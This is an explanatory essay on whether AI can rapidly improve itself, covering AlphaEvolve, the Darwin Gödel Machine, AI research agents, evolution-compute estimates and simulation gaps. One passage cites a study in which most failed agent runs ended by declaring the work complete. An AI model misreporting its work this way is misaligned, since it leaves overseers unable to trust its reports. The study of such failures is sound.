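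OpenAI used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to get the Navier–Stokes result, which looks like a counterexample. Naam answers that the number of agents doesn't show what the extra ones contributed. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* is more hopeful about large groups. OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents and gives them tools to message each other, whereas earlier designs imposed a fixed hierarchy. Experiments on older systems may therefore underestimate what agents trained to cooperate can do, though such groups may also be prone to groupthink.

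There may also be a limit on how much research can happen at once. If one experiment has to finish before anyone can design the next, adding more researchers won't speed up the work. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds such a limit to the usual model, so the outcome also depends on how quickly better technology raises the limit.

### Time, money and complexity

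Even without crowding, each round of AI improvement takes time. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth cannot approach infinity at a fixed date unless the time per round shrinks rapidly towards zero. If every round took three months and doubled the efficiency of AI software, efficiency would rise 16-fold a year, which is extremely fast but still ordinary exponential growth. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson identify the months needed to train each new model and limited computing power for experiments as the two main obstacles. They think plausible workarounds exist for both.

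Lambert's third source of friction is company politics. Agents already make local improvements that cost less than a million dollars a day in computing, but managers are unlikely to give them billions of dollars' worth of chips for experiments of their own. Companies also need those chips to serve customers. Lambert considers this a minor obstacle to progress, and it would shrink if the agents' experiments kept succeeding.

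These frictions reflect an idea that Lambert takes from Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft. Allen's "complexity brake" is the idea that the more scientists learn about intelligence, the harder the next step becomes. As evidence, the passage Lambert quotes says that patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900. Patent counts are poor evidence, since they depend on law and business habits as well as inventiveness. Work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, which Noahpinion summarises, is more relevant. They find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, and estimate that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

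Lambert still thinks models will take over much of the engineering and then many small experiments, and might soon be able to replace most remote workers. Lambert doubts the next step, in which AI would have to discover a new approach as important as the reasoning models of 2024 and 2025.

### The economy as the thing that improves

In *When Machines Improve Machines*, the philosopher Magnus Vinding says he thinks the usual picture of machines improving machines leaves out most of what produces the improvement. People already use their newest tools to build the next ones, and Vinding points out that those tools come from the whole economy, of which programmers are a small part. In his view, even if there were a million times as many programmers, chip production and energy would soon limit progress, and speeding it up further would require expanding the entire economy. Vinding therefore asks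 whether the economy can explode, rather than whether intelligence can.

Vinding borrows a 2010 example from Naam. Intel's engineers designed chips on computers with Intel's earlier chips, so better chips helped them design even better ones. The company improved its own tools for decades without runaway growth, and like most big technology firms it grew more slowly as it got larger. World economic growth has also slowed, from about 6 percent a year in the mid-1960s to about 3 percent, even though the economy doubled three times in between.

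The Intel example is weaker than it looks because its loop always depended on human engineers. Faster computers helped them but didn't produce more of them. The optimists are talking about machines that do the engineers' work as well, and Intel's history doesn't show what would happen then. This objection doesn't affect Vinding's point about chips and energy, but that point doesn't settle how far software could improve on existing hardware before those limits mattered. Vinding also concedes that growth has sped up sharply in the past, and cites Robin Hanson's suggestion that the world economy might one day double in one or two weeks.

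### Fast thinking in a slow world

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave the best-known account of what would hold back very capable AI. In the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei imagined what Naam quotes as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of AI minds that each surpass a Nobel Prize winner in many fields and work much faster. Amodei asked what else such minds would need, and named five limits:

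- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to follow one another.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but few new measurements.
- **Complexity.** Some systems are so chaotic that even a very powerful mind could predict them only a little further ahead.
- **People.** Laws, clinical trials and habits can delay a technology that already works.
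- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, however clever its designer.

Economists call two inputs complements when a shortage of one limits how much adding more of the other helps, and on this view intelligence has many complements. Amodei expected AI to eventually find ways around most of these limits, though not around physical laws. He predicted that AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years.

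That is a tenfold speed-up, much less than the 60-fold needed to do thirty years of research in six months. It is still ambitious because, by the formula for the research cycle, the work that AI can't speed up must have taken less than a tenth of the original time. That is a demanding condition for a field that relies on long clinical trials. Amodei has since become more worried about speed within AI research, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposed making laboratories wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The two positions are compatible, because AI research needs no patients or growing cells.

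AI has changed ordinary life little so far. In July 2026, Noahpinion's *What will more intelligence actually do for us?* noted that AI had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in algebra, while slightly more Americans drove long-distance trucks than a decade earlier. The writer Ruxandra Teslo blames governance and other frictions for this gap between what AI can do and its effect on ordinary life. Others suspect that extra intelligence is worth less than people assumed. A few months of very capable AI can't settle which explanation is right, since companies take years to reorganise around any new technology. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* predicts that the gap will last, because faster model development doesn't remove the obstacles to using models in the world.

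### How hard the inventions are

*The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, complains that both sides argue about how capable AI will be and hardly ever about how difficult particular inventions are. It discusses Cotra's prediction that a large population of superhuman AIs would develop near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. Epoch AI finds it quite plausible that AI will far outstrip human experts once it automates AI research, but questions whether a lack of brilliant workers is the main obstacle to building such spacecraft.

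They propose a method with three steps. A forecaster first picks a technology and defines it exactly, for example a probe that lands in another star system, builds copies of itself from local materials and launches them onward. The forecaster then states assumptions about the AI, such as how many workers there are, how fast they run and what machines they can control. Finally, the forecaster estimates how long those workers would need, or what resources they would use, and repeats the estimate with other assumptions.

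Epoch AI knows of only one public example. Damon Binder designed a minimal solar power system that an economy with plenty of robot labour could build, and found that it could double in size in a matter of weeks. Binder assumes the robots are already available, so his estimate doesn't include the time it would take to get them.

One objection is that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do. Epoch AI answers that a forecaster can start by considering a billion AIs that merely match top human experts. If those could build a technology in a few years, smarter ones could too. But even if expert-level AIs would fail, smarter ones might still succeed.

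Epoch AI also points to past successes. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, and Arthur C. Clarke described communications satellites about 19 years early. Epoch AI admits it chose cases that support its argument. The cases also show that a sound design reveals little about how long it will take to build, which the third step of the method has to estimate. It took 41 years to get from Tsiolkovsky's calculation to the first rocket in space.

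In *Technology as a Search Problem*, the engineering writer Brian Potter (2026) gives one reason such delays are long. He describes invention as a search through every possible arrangement of parts, materials and natural effects, almost none of which work. Wikipedia lists 272 named equations describing regularities in nature. There are about 12 billion ways to combine five of them, before anyone picks a material. Better theory can rule out most of these without a test, and fast thinkers would be good at that. The remaining candidates still need testing, and how long that takes depends on the technology.

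### Questions that evidence could answer

The optimists, the people who expect friction and the people who expect a slow outside world disagree on at least six points:

1. **Does AI software get harder to improve faster than better AI adds research effort?** The optimists think not. Companies could help to settle this by publishing how much efficiency they gained and how much research it took. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, asks them for such data, because some methods help only in very large training runs and can distort the measurement.
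2. **Do extra copies help as much as extra people?** A laboratory could give the same unsolved problems to 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 agents for the same length of time, and compare the results with those of human teams of different sizes.
3. **Can AI choose which ideas deserve an expensive test?** Agents and experienced researchers could each predict the results of large experiments in advance. Lambert's view would look much weaker if the agents won regularly, including on changes that must improve many abilities at once.
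4. **How short can a round of AI improvement become?** The time between successive models, and the share of it spent on training, would show whether rounds are shrinking towards days or stopping at some minimum.
5. **How much physical testing does a given technology need?** Epoch AI's method could produce estimates for a new drug or a self-copying factory, and the first projects with large amounts of AI labour would show whether they were any good.
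6. **Do institutions speed up when good ideas arrive faster?** If AI produced ten times as many promising drugs, the number that regulators approved each year and the time each one took would show whether Amodei's human limits had moved.

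## What fast evolutionary search has achieved

The optimists' fourth premise, that much trial and error can happen in software, has the most direct evidence of the five. Programmers have done a version of this, called evolutionary search, for decades. A computer produces many variants of a solution, scores each one with a test called the evaluator, keeps the best and varies those again.

Older systems changed programs at random or by hand-written rules, and most changes did nothing useful. A language model has learned from a great deal of code, so its changes are more like a competent programmer's guesses.

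### How AlphaEvolve works

The best-known system of this kind is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe how it works. A person first supplies a program that already solves the problem, however badly, and marks the parts that may change. The same person writes the evaluator, which takes any solution and returns one or more numbers. Then a loop begins:

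1. The system picks a parent program from a database of earlier attempts, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. It puts them into a prompt with their scores and any background material from the user.
3. A language model proposes an edit, usually as a piece of old code and the new code that should replace it.
4. The evaluator runs the edited program and scores it.
5. The program goes into the database, where it may become a parent in its turn.

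The database selects programs in a way that favours high scorers but also preserves variety. Its design draws on two older methods, one that keeps the best program of each distinct type and another that splits the population into "islands" that evolve mostly apart. Without a way to preserve variety, near-copies of an early success would soon fill the database.

Testing often takes the most computing time. AlphaEvolve tries each new program on small, easy cases first and runs the long tests only on those that pass. It can spend about 100 computer-hours testing a single variant because a few thousand attempts are enough. FunSearch, its predecessor, needed millions of attempts, so each test had to finish within 20 minutes on one processor.

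Novikov and colleagues also tested AlphaEvolve with parts of the system removed. Results got clearly worse when every attempt started from the same original program, and when the system used only a small language model. AlphaEvolve therefore needs both good guesses and a way to build on earlier ones.

### What AlphaEvolve found

The most famous result is a way to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers, using fewer multiplications. The ordinary method takes 64 multiplications for two 4 × 4 matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying his method twice gives 49 for 4 × 4 matrices. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48 and works for complex numbers, the first improvement for complex 4 × 4 matrices in 56 years. A programmer can divide a large matrix into blocks and use the method at every level, so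 the work for an n × n matrix grows roughly as n^2.79 instead of n^2.81.

Novikov and colleagues also tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer on about 75 percent and beat it on about 20 percent. Many of the gains were small. In 11 dimensions, it fitted 593 equal spheres around a central one, beating the record of 592. On Paul Erdős's problem about overlapping sets, it lowered a bound from 0.380926 to 0.380924. Mathematicians outside the team, including Terence Tao, suggested most of the problems and advised on how to state them.

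The results inside Google are worth more money. A machine in a data centre can run out of memory while its processors still have spare capacity. AlphaEvolve wrote a short rule for assigning jobs to machines that makes this less common. A simulator that replayed past workloads scored the candidate rules. An inaccurate simulator could have misled the search, but measurements on the real machines agreed with it. The rule recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's computing power.

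AlphaEvolve also sped up one of the calculations used to train Gemini, the language model that AlphaEvolve itself runs on. The calculation became 23 percent faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent. This is literally recursive self-improvement, but a weak form of it. By the formula for the research cycle, the calculation must originally have taken about 5 percent of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. If each success saved 1 percent of the remaining time, Google would need 69 of them to halve the training time.

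The saving in engineers' time was larger. Novikov and colleagues report that work that used to take several months now takes days, though Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), gives the earlier time as weeks.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) listed many more uses. In two days, the system found better rules for what a computer should keep in its fast memory, which had previously taken people months of concentrated work. It cut errors in detecting DNA variants by 30 percent. It also raised the share of cases in which a model for planning electricity grids found workable solutions from 14 percent to over 88 percent. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. That was a far bigger gain than Google got on Gemini, presumably because Google's engineers had already made more of the possible improvements.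 Google DeepMind chose these examples and doesn't say how many attempts failed.

Other groups can do this too. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

AlphaEvolve improves the program a user gives it, but its own loop stays the same. Researchers at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and Sakana AI built the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which the agent that writes the code itself evolves (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, *Darwin Gödel Machine*, 2025). It is named after the Gödel machine, an older theoretical idea for a system that rewrites itself only when it has proved that the change will help. Nobody can produce such proofs in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead.

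Each agent consists of a fixed language model and the code around it, such as its tools and the instructions for using them. In each round, an agent from the archive studies the records of its own attempts at programming tasks, proposes one new feature and edits its own code to add it. The new agent then attempts ten tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, and the more promising agents are then tested on up to 200 tasks. Agents with high scores and few offspring are the most likely to be chosen as parents, but any agent in the archive can be chosen.

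After 80 rounds, the agent solved 50 percent of tasks on SWE-bench, a test based on real software problems, up from 20 percent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, its score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The gains came from ordinary engineering improvements, such as viewing only part of a file and choosing the best of several attempts at a task.

Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with two reduced versions. In one, the original agent made all the changes, and progress soon tapered off. This comparison matters more for recursive self-improvement, because it suggests that as agents got better at programming, they also got better at improving agents. In the other version, each agent built only on the latest one, so a single bad change held back everything after it. The full system could recover from bad changes, and the ancestors of its best agent include two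 that scored worse than their parents.

The improvements also worked with other language models, though not equally well. The final agent scored 59.5 percent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up from the original agent's 19 percent. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the score rose only from 23 to 33 percent.

One run took about two weeks, with two agents in progress at a time and about eight hours to make and test each one. That is very fast for a generation, but the system could not change the language model or the rules for choosing parents. Better tools can only help a model do what it can almost do already, so progress would probably have levelled off.

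Later systems have removed some of the restrictions. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by its whole line of descendants as well as its own score, and Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its tools during a task. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) highlights Hyperagents, a 2026 successor that can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself and that improved in several fields, not only programming.

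Some searches now work on model training too. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists two examples in which agents had a numerical score to improve. Agents from the company Prime Intellect beat the human speed record for training a small language model, and a system from the company Weco improves the tools and instructions of an automated experimenter.

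### Rerunning natural evolution

All of these systems start from human work, because people wrote the first programs and the text that the language models learned from. A more ambitious plan would repeat the natural evolution that produced human intelligence. That process required no understanding, so a large enough computer might be able to produce intelligence the same way.

In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to simulate the evolution of nervous systems. There are about 10¹⁹ insects, with perhaps 10⁵ neurons each. A generous allowance for other animals brings the total to 10²⁵ neurons alive at any time. A very simple simulation of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations a second, while a detailed one may take ten billion. Shulman and Bostrom calculated that simulating a billion years of evolution in one year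 would require between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, or between 3 × 10³⁸ and 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP in total.

In a 2020 report on forecasting AI from biological comparisons, Cotra estimated that it would take about 10⁴¹ FLOP to simulate evolution. This is far below the 3 × 10⁴⁴ FLOP that Shulman and Bostrom's simple neuron model would require, because Cotra assumed that the typical animal in our evolutionary past had a much smaller brain.

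Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 15 million Nvidia H100s, and that the total was doubling about every seven months. At that rate, the total is now equivalent to about 50 million H100s. Each H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, so with some allowance for idle time, all the chips together could do about 10³⁰ FLOP in a year. They would need 100 billion years to do 10⁴¹ FLOP, about seven times the age of the universe.

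Continued doubling changes the answer completely. If a calculation needs C operations and the world can now do c in a year, a single year's computing becomes enough after

(7/12) · log₂(C/c) years.

For Cotra's estimate that means about 37 doublings, or 21 years.

| Estimate | FLOP needed | Years at present compute | Years until one year's compute is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, lowest | 3 × 10³⁸ | 300 million | 16 |
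| Cotra | 10⁴¹ | 100 billion | 21 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, simple neurons | 3 × 10⁴⁴ | 300 trillion | 28 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, highest | 3 × 10⁵¹ | 3 × 10²¹ | 42 |

A tenfold error in the biology shifts the date by less than two years, but an error in the doubling matters far more. Another 37 doublings are very hard to believe, because AI chips already draw tens of gigawatts. Even if they became a thousand times more efficient, the last year of Cotra's schedule would need more power than the Earth receives from the sun.

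The estimates may be too low because they count only nervous systems, and a simulation would also need a world in which the animals could find food and be eaten. They may also be too high, because evolution selected animals for leaving offspring, while engineers could select for intelligence directly and leave most insects out of the simulation.

A deeper problem is that the estimates assume one run would be enough. Anyone who asks how likely evolution was to produce intelligence must come from a planet where it did. Even if this happens on only one suitable planet in a trillion, it would still happen somewhere in a large enough universe, and the inhabitants would see a history of success just like ours. Our existence is therefore poor evidence that evolution tends to produce intelligence. If each run succeeds with probability p, engineers should expect to need 1/p runs. A chance of one in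 a trillion would raise Cotra's figure to 10⁵³ FLOP and add another 23 years of doubling.

Shulman and Bostrom looked for evidence unaffected by this selection effect. Octopuses and crows evolved considerable intelligence separately from us, and we could have existed even if they hadn't. So the step from simple nervous systems to fairly clever animals is probably not very rare. This evidence doesn't apply to earlier steps that all these animals share, such as the first complex cells, or to language, which only one species has.

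Timing is another clue to how many hard steps evolution took. The physicist Brandon Carter considered steps so unlikely that each would normally take much longer than a planet stays habitable. On the rare planets where n such steps all happen within the habitable time T, the average gap between them is T/(n + 1), and so is the average time left after the last one. Earth probably has about one billion habitable years left out of five or six, which suggests four or five hard steps. Nervous systems are only about 600 million years old, so few of those steps can have come after them. But the spacing hardly depends on whether each step had one chance in a hundred or one in a trillion, so we can't use it to estimate how many times engineers would have to rerun the difficult parts.

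Philosophers also disagree about how to reason from one's own existence. Some think we should favour theories on which more observers exist, which makes it more probable that observers evolve easily, but others reject this rule.

### Where a computer can check the answer

In software, somebody has to write the evaluator for an evolutionary search, and this limits the method more than the supply of variants does. Natural selection needed nobody to write one, because animals that failed left no offspring. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 recent papers and found that the evaluator was the bottleneck in every branch of the subject. They rank evaluators from formal proof checkers, the strongest, down to a model's opinion of its own work, the weakest, and found self-improvement more convincing where the evaluator was better. They did not measure this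 as a correlation, and one person sorted the papers, but AlphaEvolve fits the pattern. Its designers restrict it to problems that a machine can grade and exclude any that need experiments by hand.

Writing a good evaluator can also be slow. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months finding the constraints and scores that would guide it to valid solutions. A project may therefore take most of a year even if the search itself takes only days.

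Mathematics has the best evaluators of any field. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents solved the forced Navier–Stokes problem by proving that a fluid that starts smooth, and is pushed only by a smooth force, can reach infinite speed in a finite time. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Can AI solve a Millennium Prize problem?*, the fluid in the solution starts at rest and forms a vortex that shrinks and speeds up while its total energy stays finite.

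IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that OpenAI began with easier problems, including a related one about the Euler equations, on which nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours. According to the article, about 10,000 agents then worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours, exchanging 2.7 million messages and writing roughly 130 billion tokens, and another model spent 17 more hours translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

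That comes to 880,000 hours of work, or 440 years at 2,000 hours a year. Each agent wrote about 41 tokens a second, close to the 50 assumed earlier for a typical copy. So a company fit centuries of working time into four days for one precisely defined problem, though nobody knows how much of that time was useful.

The agents passed arguments to one another instead of generating new programs from the ones that scored best, so this was not quite evolutionary search. The Lean check came after they had found the proof, so they must have been able to tell good steps from bad ones without it. This is easier in mathematics because each step either follows or doesn't. OpenAI also started after hearing rumours that two researchers had solved a related problem, so it had some reason to think the effort would succeed.

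Elliptic curves, which are equations such as y² = x³ + ax + b, are a simpler example. Mathematicians look for solutions in which x and y are fractions. Known solutions can be combined to make new ones, and the rank of a curve is roughly the number of independent solutions needed to generate all the rest. *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (Quanta Magazine, November 2026) reported that AI-assisted searches had raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32 since August. The searches used a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006.

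A computer can easily confirm that 32 given solutions are independent, so this is an ideal problem for fast search. But mathematicians would most like to know whether ranks can grow without limit. A new record does not settle that, because a higher one might or might not exist. Settling it would take a proof, and the score does not show how to find one.

### Where only an expert can judge

Much research has no such score. In the study that Salvaggio describes, Kirgis and colleagues took two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave the central question of each to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model has changed in character. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for using the model, and further money for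 experiments. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation, because the agent investigates the same question as the original study without seeing it.

The original authors graded the agents' two papers as conference reviewers would and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the choice of data hard to justify, the conclusions too strong for the evidence and the writing almost impossible to understand. Before the experiment, twelve of the study's co-authors had estimated the chance of a paper that deserved at least a weak acceptance, and their median estimate was 30 percent.

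The agents handled the engineering much better than the co-authors had expected. The agents read the literature, repaired faulty machines and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no help. Nine of the eleven co-authors had predicted that an agent would get stuck in errors it couldn't resolve. The agents' first hypotheses also resembled those of the human authors.

The agents went wrong when their first ideas failed. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other tried six approaches, ruled them all out within 14 hours on weak evidence, and spent the rest of its time on a paper arguing that no solution of that kind existed. Both had plenty of money left. R&D World puts their spending at $1,130 and $1,235.

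The agents did have an evaluator of sorts, because they sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later complained about. A separate AI reviewer inside the system never recommended acceptance. But the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims until little was left. Evolutionary search would have replaced a variant with such scores, whereas these agents kept revising a single line of work, much like the reduced Darwin Gödel Machine that built only on its latest version.

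An obvious next experiment is to start a hundred such projects and let AI reviewers choose which ones continue. This would work only if the reviewers can recognise a good paper, and we can't tell from this study whether they can. Both papers were bad, so reviewers that reject everything would have looked just as accurate.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that a machine had written them. The agents also could not give up without submitting a paper. Some of the study's leaders acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. To check whether their software was to blame, the researchers repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own system. That agent found better data, but it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days and made most of the same mistakes. The researchers could not test Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model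 at the time, because the company had limited the model's abilities in AI research.

Results from newer models look similar so far, though none comes from an exact repeat. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (October 2026) describes agents running GPT-6.1 Sol that chose their own questions and wrote five papers. Two other AI models reviewed the papers. One rated all five good enough for a workshop, which has a lower bar than a conference's main programme, and the other was stricter. Neither rated any paper as clearly good enough for a main programme. They gave high marks for correctness and lower ones for novelty, and nearly always judged the main answer partly predictable from the study's design. AI reviews are weaker evidence than reviews by human experts, but the human experts had also complained about a lack of original ideas.

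Agents are also poor judges of whether they have finished. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of the field, cites a study of ten models in which 641 of 849 failed runs ended with a message that the work was complete. It also describes an experiment in which reviewers rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than those of human researchers, but the human ideas did better when experts carried out both sets. Scoring ideas before anyone has tried them is apparently not very useful, which makes it hard to search through ideas as quickly as AlphaEvolve searches through programs.

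The division of labour between people and AI may be starting to shift inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13 percent in March to 35 percent in October, although researchers may also have changed which tasks they hand over. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) reports that OpenAI researchers working on the first and largest stage of training for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. One said that the main idea came from a person but began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Another had no confidence that people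 would stay ahead at producing ideas for much longer.

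## Where simulation can replace experiment

Most research concerns things outside the computer, such as robots, cells and patients. An evolutionary search can work on them in software only if a program can predict how each candidate would behave, and any error in the prediction becomes an error in the candidate's score. The simulator gap is the difference between performance in simulation and performance in reality. It is zero for chess, can be large for a robot that folds laundry, and is unknown for most new drugs.

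### Games with known rules

AlphaZero could master chess entirely in simulation because it had the complete rules. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it learned by playing against itself. A neural network takes a position, assigns a probability to each move and predicts the result. Before each move, the program uses the network to explore 800 possible continuations. Training then adjusts the network so that its probabilities match the moves that ranked highest in this search and its predictions match how the games ended. The improved network guides the search in later games, which produces better games for training.

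AlphaZero started with random moves and overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training. The fully trained version won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish and drew the other 72. During training it also discovered, and often played, the twelve openings most popular with human players. People had developed those openings over generations, so this may be the clearest case of a machine repeating generations of human learning in less than a day.

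Most of the speed came from playing many games at once. At 40 milliseconds a move, a game of 100 moves takes four seconds, so 44 million such games in a row would take more than five years. DeepMind generated that many games in nine hours using 5,000 chips.

OpenAI Five, a system from 2019, did something similar in Dota 2, a video game for two teams of five. OpenAI reported that the system played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota 2 in ten months. The table compares the two systems, assuming that each board game takes people an hour.

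| Program and game | Simulated play | Calendar time | Times faster than real time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million games, or 5,000 years | 9 hours | 4.9 million |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million games, or 2,700 years | 12 hours | 2 million |
| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million games, or 2,400 years | 34 hours | 620,000 |
| OpenAI Five, Dota 2 | 45,000 years | 10 months | 54,000 |

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that OpenAI Five beat the world champions and, in an online showcase, 99.4 percent of human players. Its ten-month run included only 180 days of actual training, because the engineers had to restart it several times and undo some changes.

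OpenAI Five learned much less from each hour of play than a person does. A professional who played eight hours a day for ten years would get about 3.3 years of experience, and the system needed more than 13,000 times as much. It was also trained on only 17 of the game's characters, or "heroes". When OpenAI tried 25, the system reached roughly the level of the top 5 percent of players but was not improving fast enough to reach professional level in time for the match. OpenAI conceded that so much experience "can be impractical outside of a game or simulated environment".

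### Robots

OpenAI trained a program entirely in simulation to turn a block in the fingers of a robotic hand, and the program then worked on a real hand. Engineers often achieve this transfer by varying the friction, weights and lighting from one simulated attempt to the next, so that the program can handle real conditions as one more variation.

This doesn't always work, because a simulator can be wrong in many ways at once. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a review, describes the gap between simulation and reality as many smaller gaps, each from a physical process that the simulation gets wrong. *World Models* (2026), a survey, sorts them into two groups: wrong textures and lighting in simulated camera images, and simplified physics for friction, contact, soft materials and motor delays. A robot that folds a shirt has to cope with all of these.

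For simpler jobs, a carefully calibrated simulation can predict much of how well a real robot will perform. The company X Square Robot adjusted its simulated arms until they followed the same path as real ones to within millimetres. Its paper *X2Real* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.84 between simulated and real scores, where 1 would be perfect. The simulated scores therefore account for about 70 percent of the variation in the real ones, which is good enough to discard bad designs but not to choose between two that are nearly equal.

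X Square Robot also tested four leading control programs on its 44 simulated tasks. The best succeeded in 53.9 percent of attempts in familiar settings and 34.3 percent in unfamiliar ones. Differences between simulation and reality can't explain this drop, because both tests took place in simulation. The programs had learned the tasks in a way that depended too much on particular scenes, and a perfect simulator would fix that only if it also supplied enough variety.

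Much of the recent work tries to replace hand-written simulators with learned world models, which are neural networks trained on recordings to predict what will happen if a robot makes a certain movement. Researchers then don't have to write down the physics of a towel, for example. But *GigaWorld-1* (2026) stresses that the model has to get the consequences of each movement right, not merely produce convincing video. A model trained mostly on successful attempts might show a cup rising even though the gripper missed it.

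World models can already help engineers rank robot controllers. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) compares results in a world model with results on real robots from 20 starting positions in each of four tasks. The correlations were strong, although scores in the model were slightly too high. But the starting positions came from the same range as the model's training data, so the experiment gives little evidence about situations that nobody has recorded, which are the ones an inventor needs to predict. *World Models* still counts the simulator gap among the biggest practical obstacles to using these models.

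Sometimes the easiest way to avoid the gap between simulation and reality is to learn from real data from the start. *World Models* describes DayDreamer, a system that learned a world model from a real robot's sensors and practised inside that model between real attempts. A four-legged robot learned to walk this way in about an hour. The method is suitable for cheap robots that can fall over safely, but not for rockets.

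Engineers can also combine the two. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) introduces SureSim, which runs many simulated tests and uses a smaller number of real ones to correct them. Statistics puts a limit on what this can save. Let r be the correlation between the simulated and real results of the same test. In the simplest version of the method, n real tests and an unlimited number of simulated ones tell the engineers as much as

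n / (1 − r²)

real tests alone. With r at 0.8, a hundred real tests are worth about 280. With r at 0.3 they are worth 110, however many billions of simulations go with them.

### Cells and patients

Biology has no set of rules as complete as that of chess, but some parts of it are predictable. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins well enough that its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry. As Scripps News reported in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, AlphaFold's strength comes from specialised data that scientists had collected over decades. Knowing a protein's shape helps chemists find a molecule that sticks to it, but researchers still need living cells, animals and eventually people to learn whether blocking the protein will help a patient and what else the molecule will do in the liver.

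Some discoveries need no simulation because the evidence is already in a database. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that agents running its Claude model had found a new system of enzymes in viruses that infect bacteria. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that the agents searched 1.9 billion groups of related proteins for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* that the search took 21.5 hours and 949 agent sessions, with no human input, and ended with 19 reports for people to review.

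One agent found a long run of repeats while reading the raw DNA beside the gene for an odd enzyme. The layout resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. Ordinary search programs would probably have missed it because they sort sequences by features people chose in advance. Anthropic says this kind of analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks or months.

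Laboratory work has been much slower. Anthropic's scientists found that the repeats produce separate short RNAs, but they had not shown that the enzyme was active or that it worked on those RNAs. The system's function was unknown in early October, and Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) still described it as unknown after an update on 28 October. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London told CNN that most of the work lies in turning an "interesting pattern" into "useful knowledge".

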